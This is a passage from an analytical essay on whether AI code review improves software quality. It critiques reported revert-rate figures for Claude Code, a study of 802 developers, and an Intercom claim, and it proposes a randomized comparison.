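Poor structure is another problem that can build up unnoticed. In March 2026, a packaging mistake exposed 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a critic's newsletter, found a function of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, and a comment recording a known bug that wasted 250,000 requests a day. The leak predates the review process that Wang describes, and the product was popular despite these problems. But a function can grow that long without customers noticing, since no one reverts a change for adding another ten lines.

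### What happens to reverts

Most of the outcome evidence consists of revert rates, the share of merged changes that a team later undoes. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, Claude Code's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. The figures also cover months before Claude Ship went on sale and reflect the team's whole process, of which Claude's review is one part.

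Taken at face value, they still don't mean that fewer changes failed. If merged pull requests exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, then:

reverts in September / reverts in June = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

That is 20% more reverts. With twice the volume, the number of reverts would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than half.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall without any gain in quality. When a feature causes problems, the team can turn off its feature flag or release a correction, and neither counts as a revert. If agents split the same work into more and smaller pull requests, each failure becomes a smaller fraction of the total. The team also tracks incidents and treats a rise in either the revert rate or the incident rate as a sign that it has only moved the human work elsewhere. This is the right safeguard, but the published figures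 cover only reverts.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found less favorable results outside the AI companies. Among 802 developers at a mid-sized company, pull requests rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, while the merge and revert rates stayed flat. The average change was therefore no more likely to be reverted than before, which contradicts the fear that quality collapses as volume grows. But a flat revert rate on 2.09 times as many pull requests means about 2.09 times as many reverts, just as doubling the volume in the example produced 12 escapes instead of 6.

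Neither result isolates the effect of approving changes without a person. A claim about the software company Intercom comes closer. ZURB's *Intercom AI approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts* reports that changes approved by an AI shipped faster and were reverted less often. However, a sensible policy sends easy changes to the AI and hard ones to people, which would produce that result even if the AI caught nothing. A fair test would take changes that qualify as safe under the policy, have a person also review a random half of them, and compare the escaped defects in the two halves some months later.
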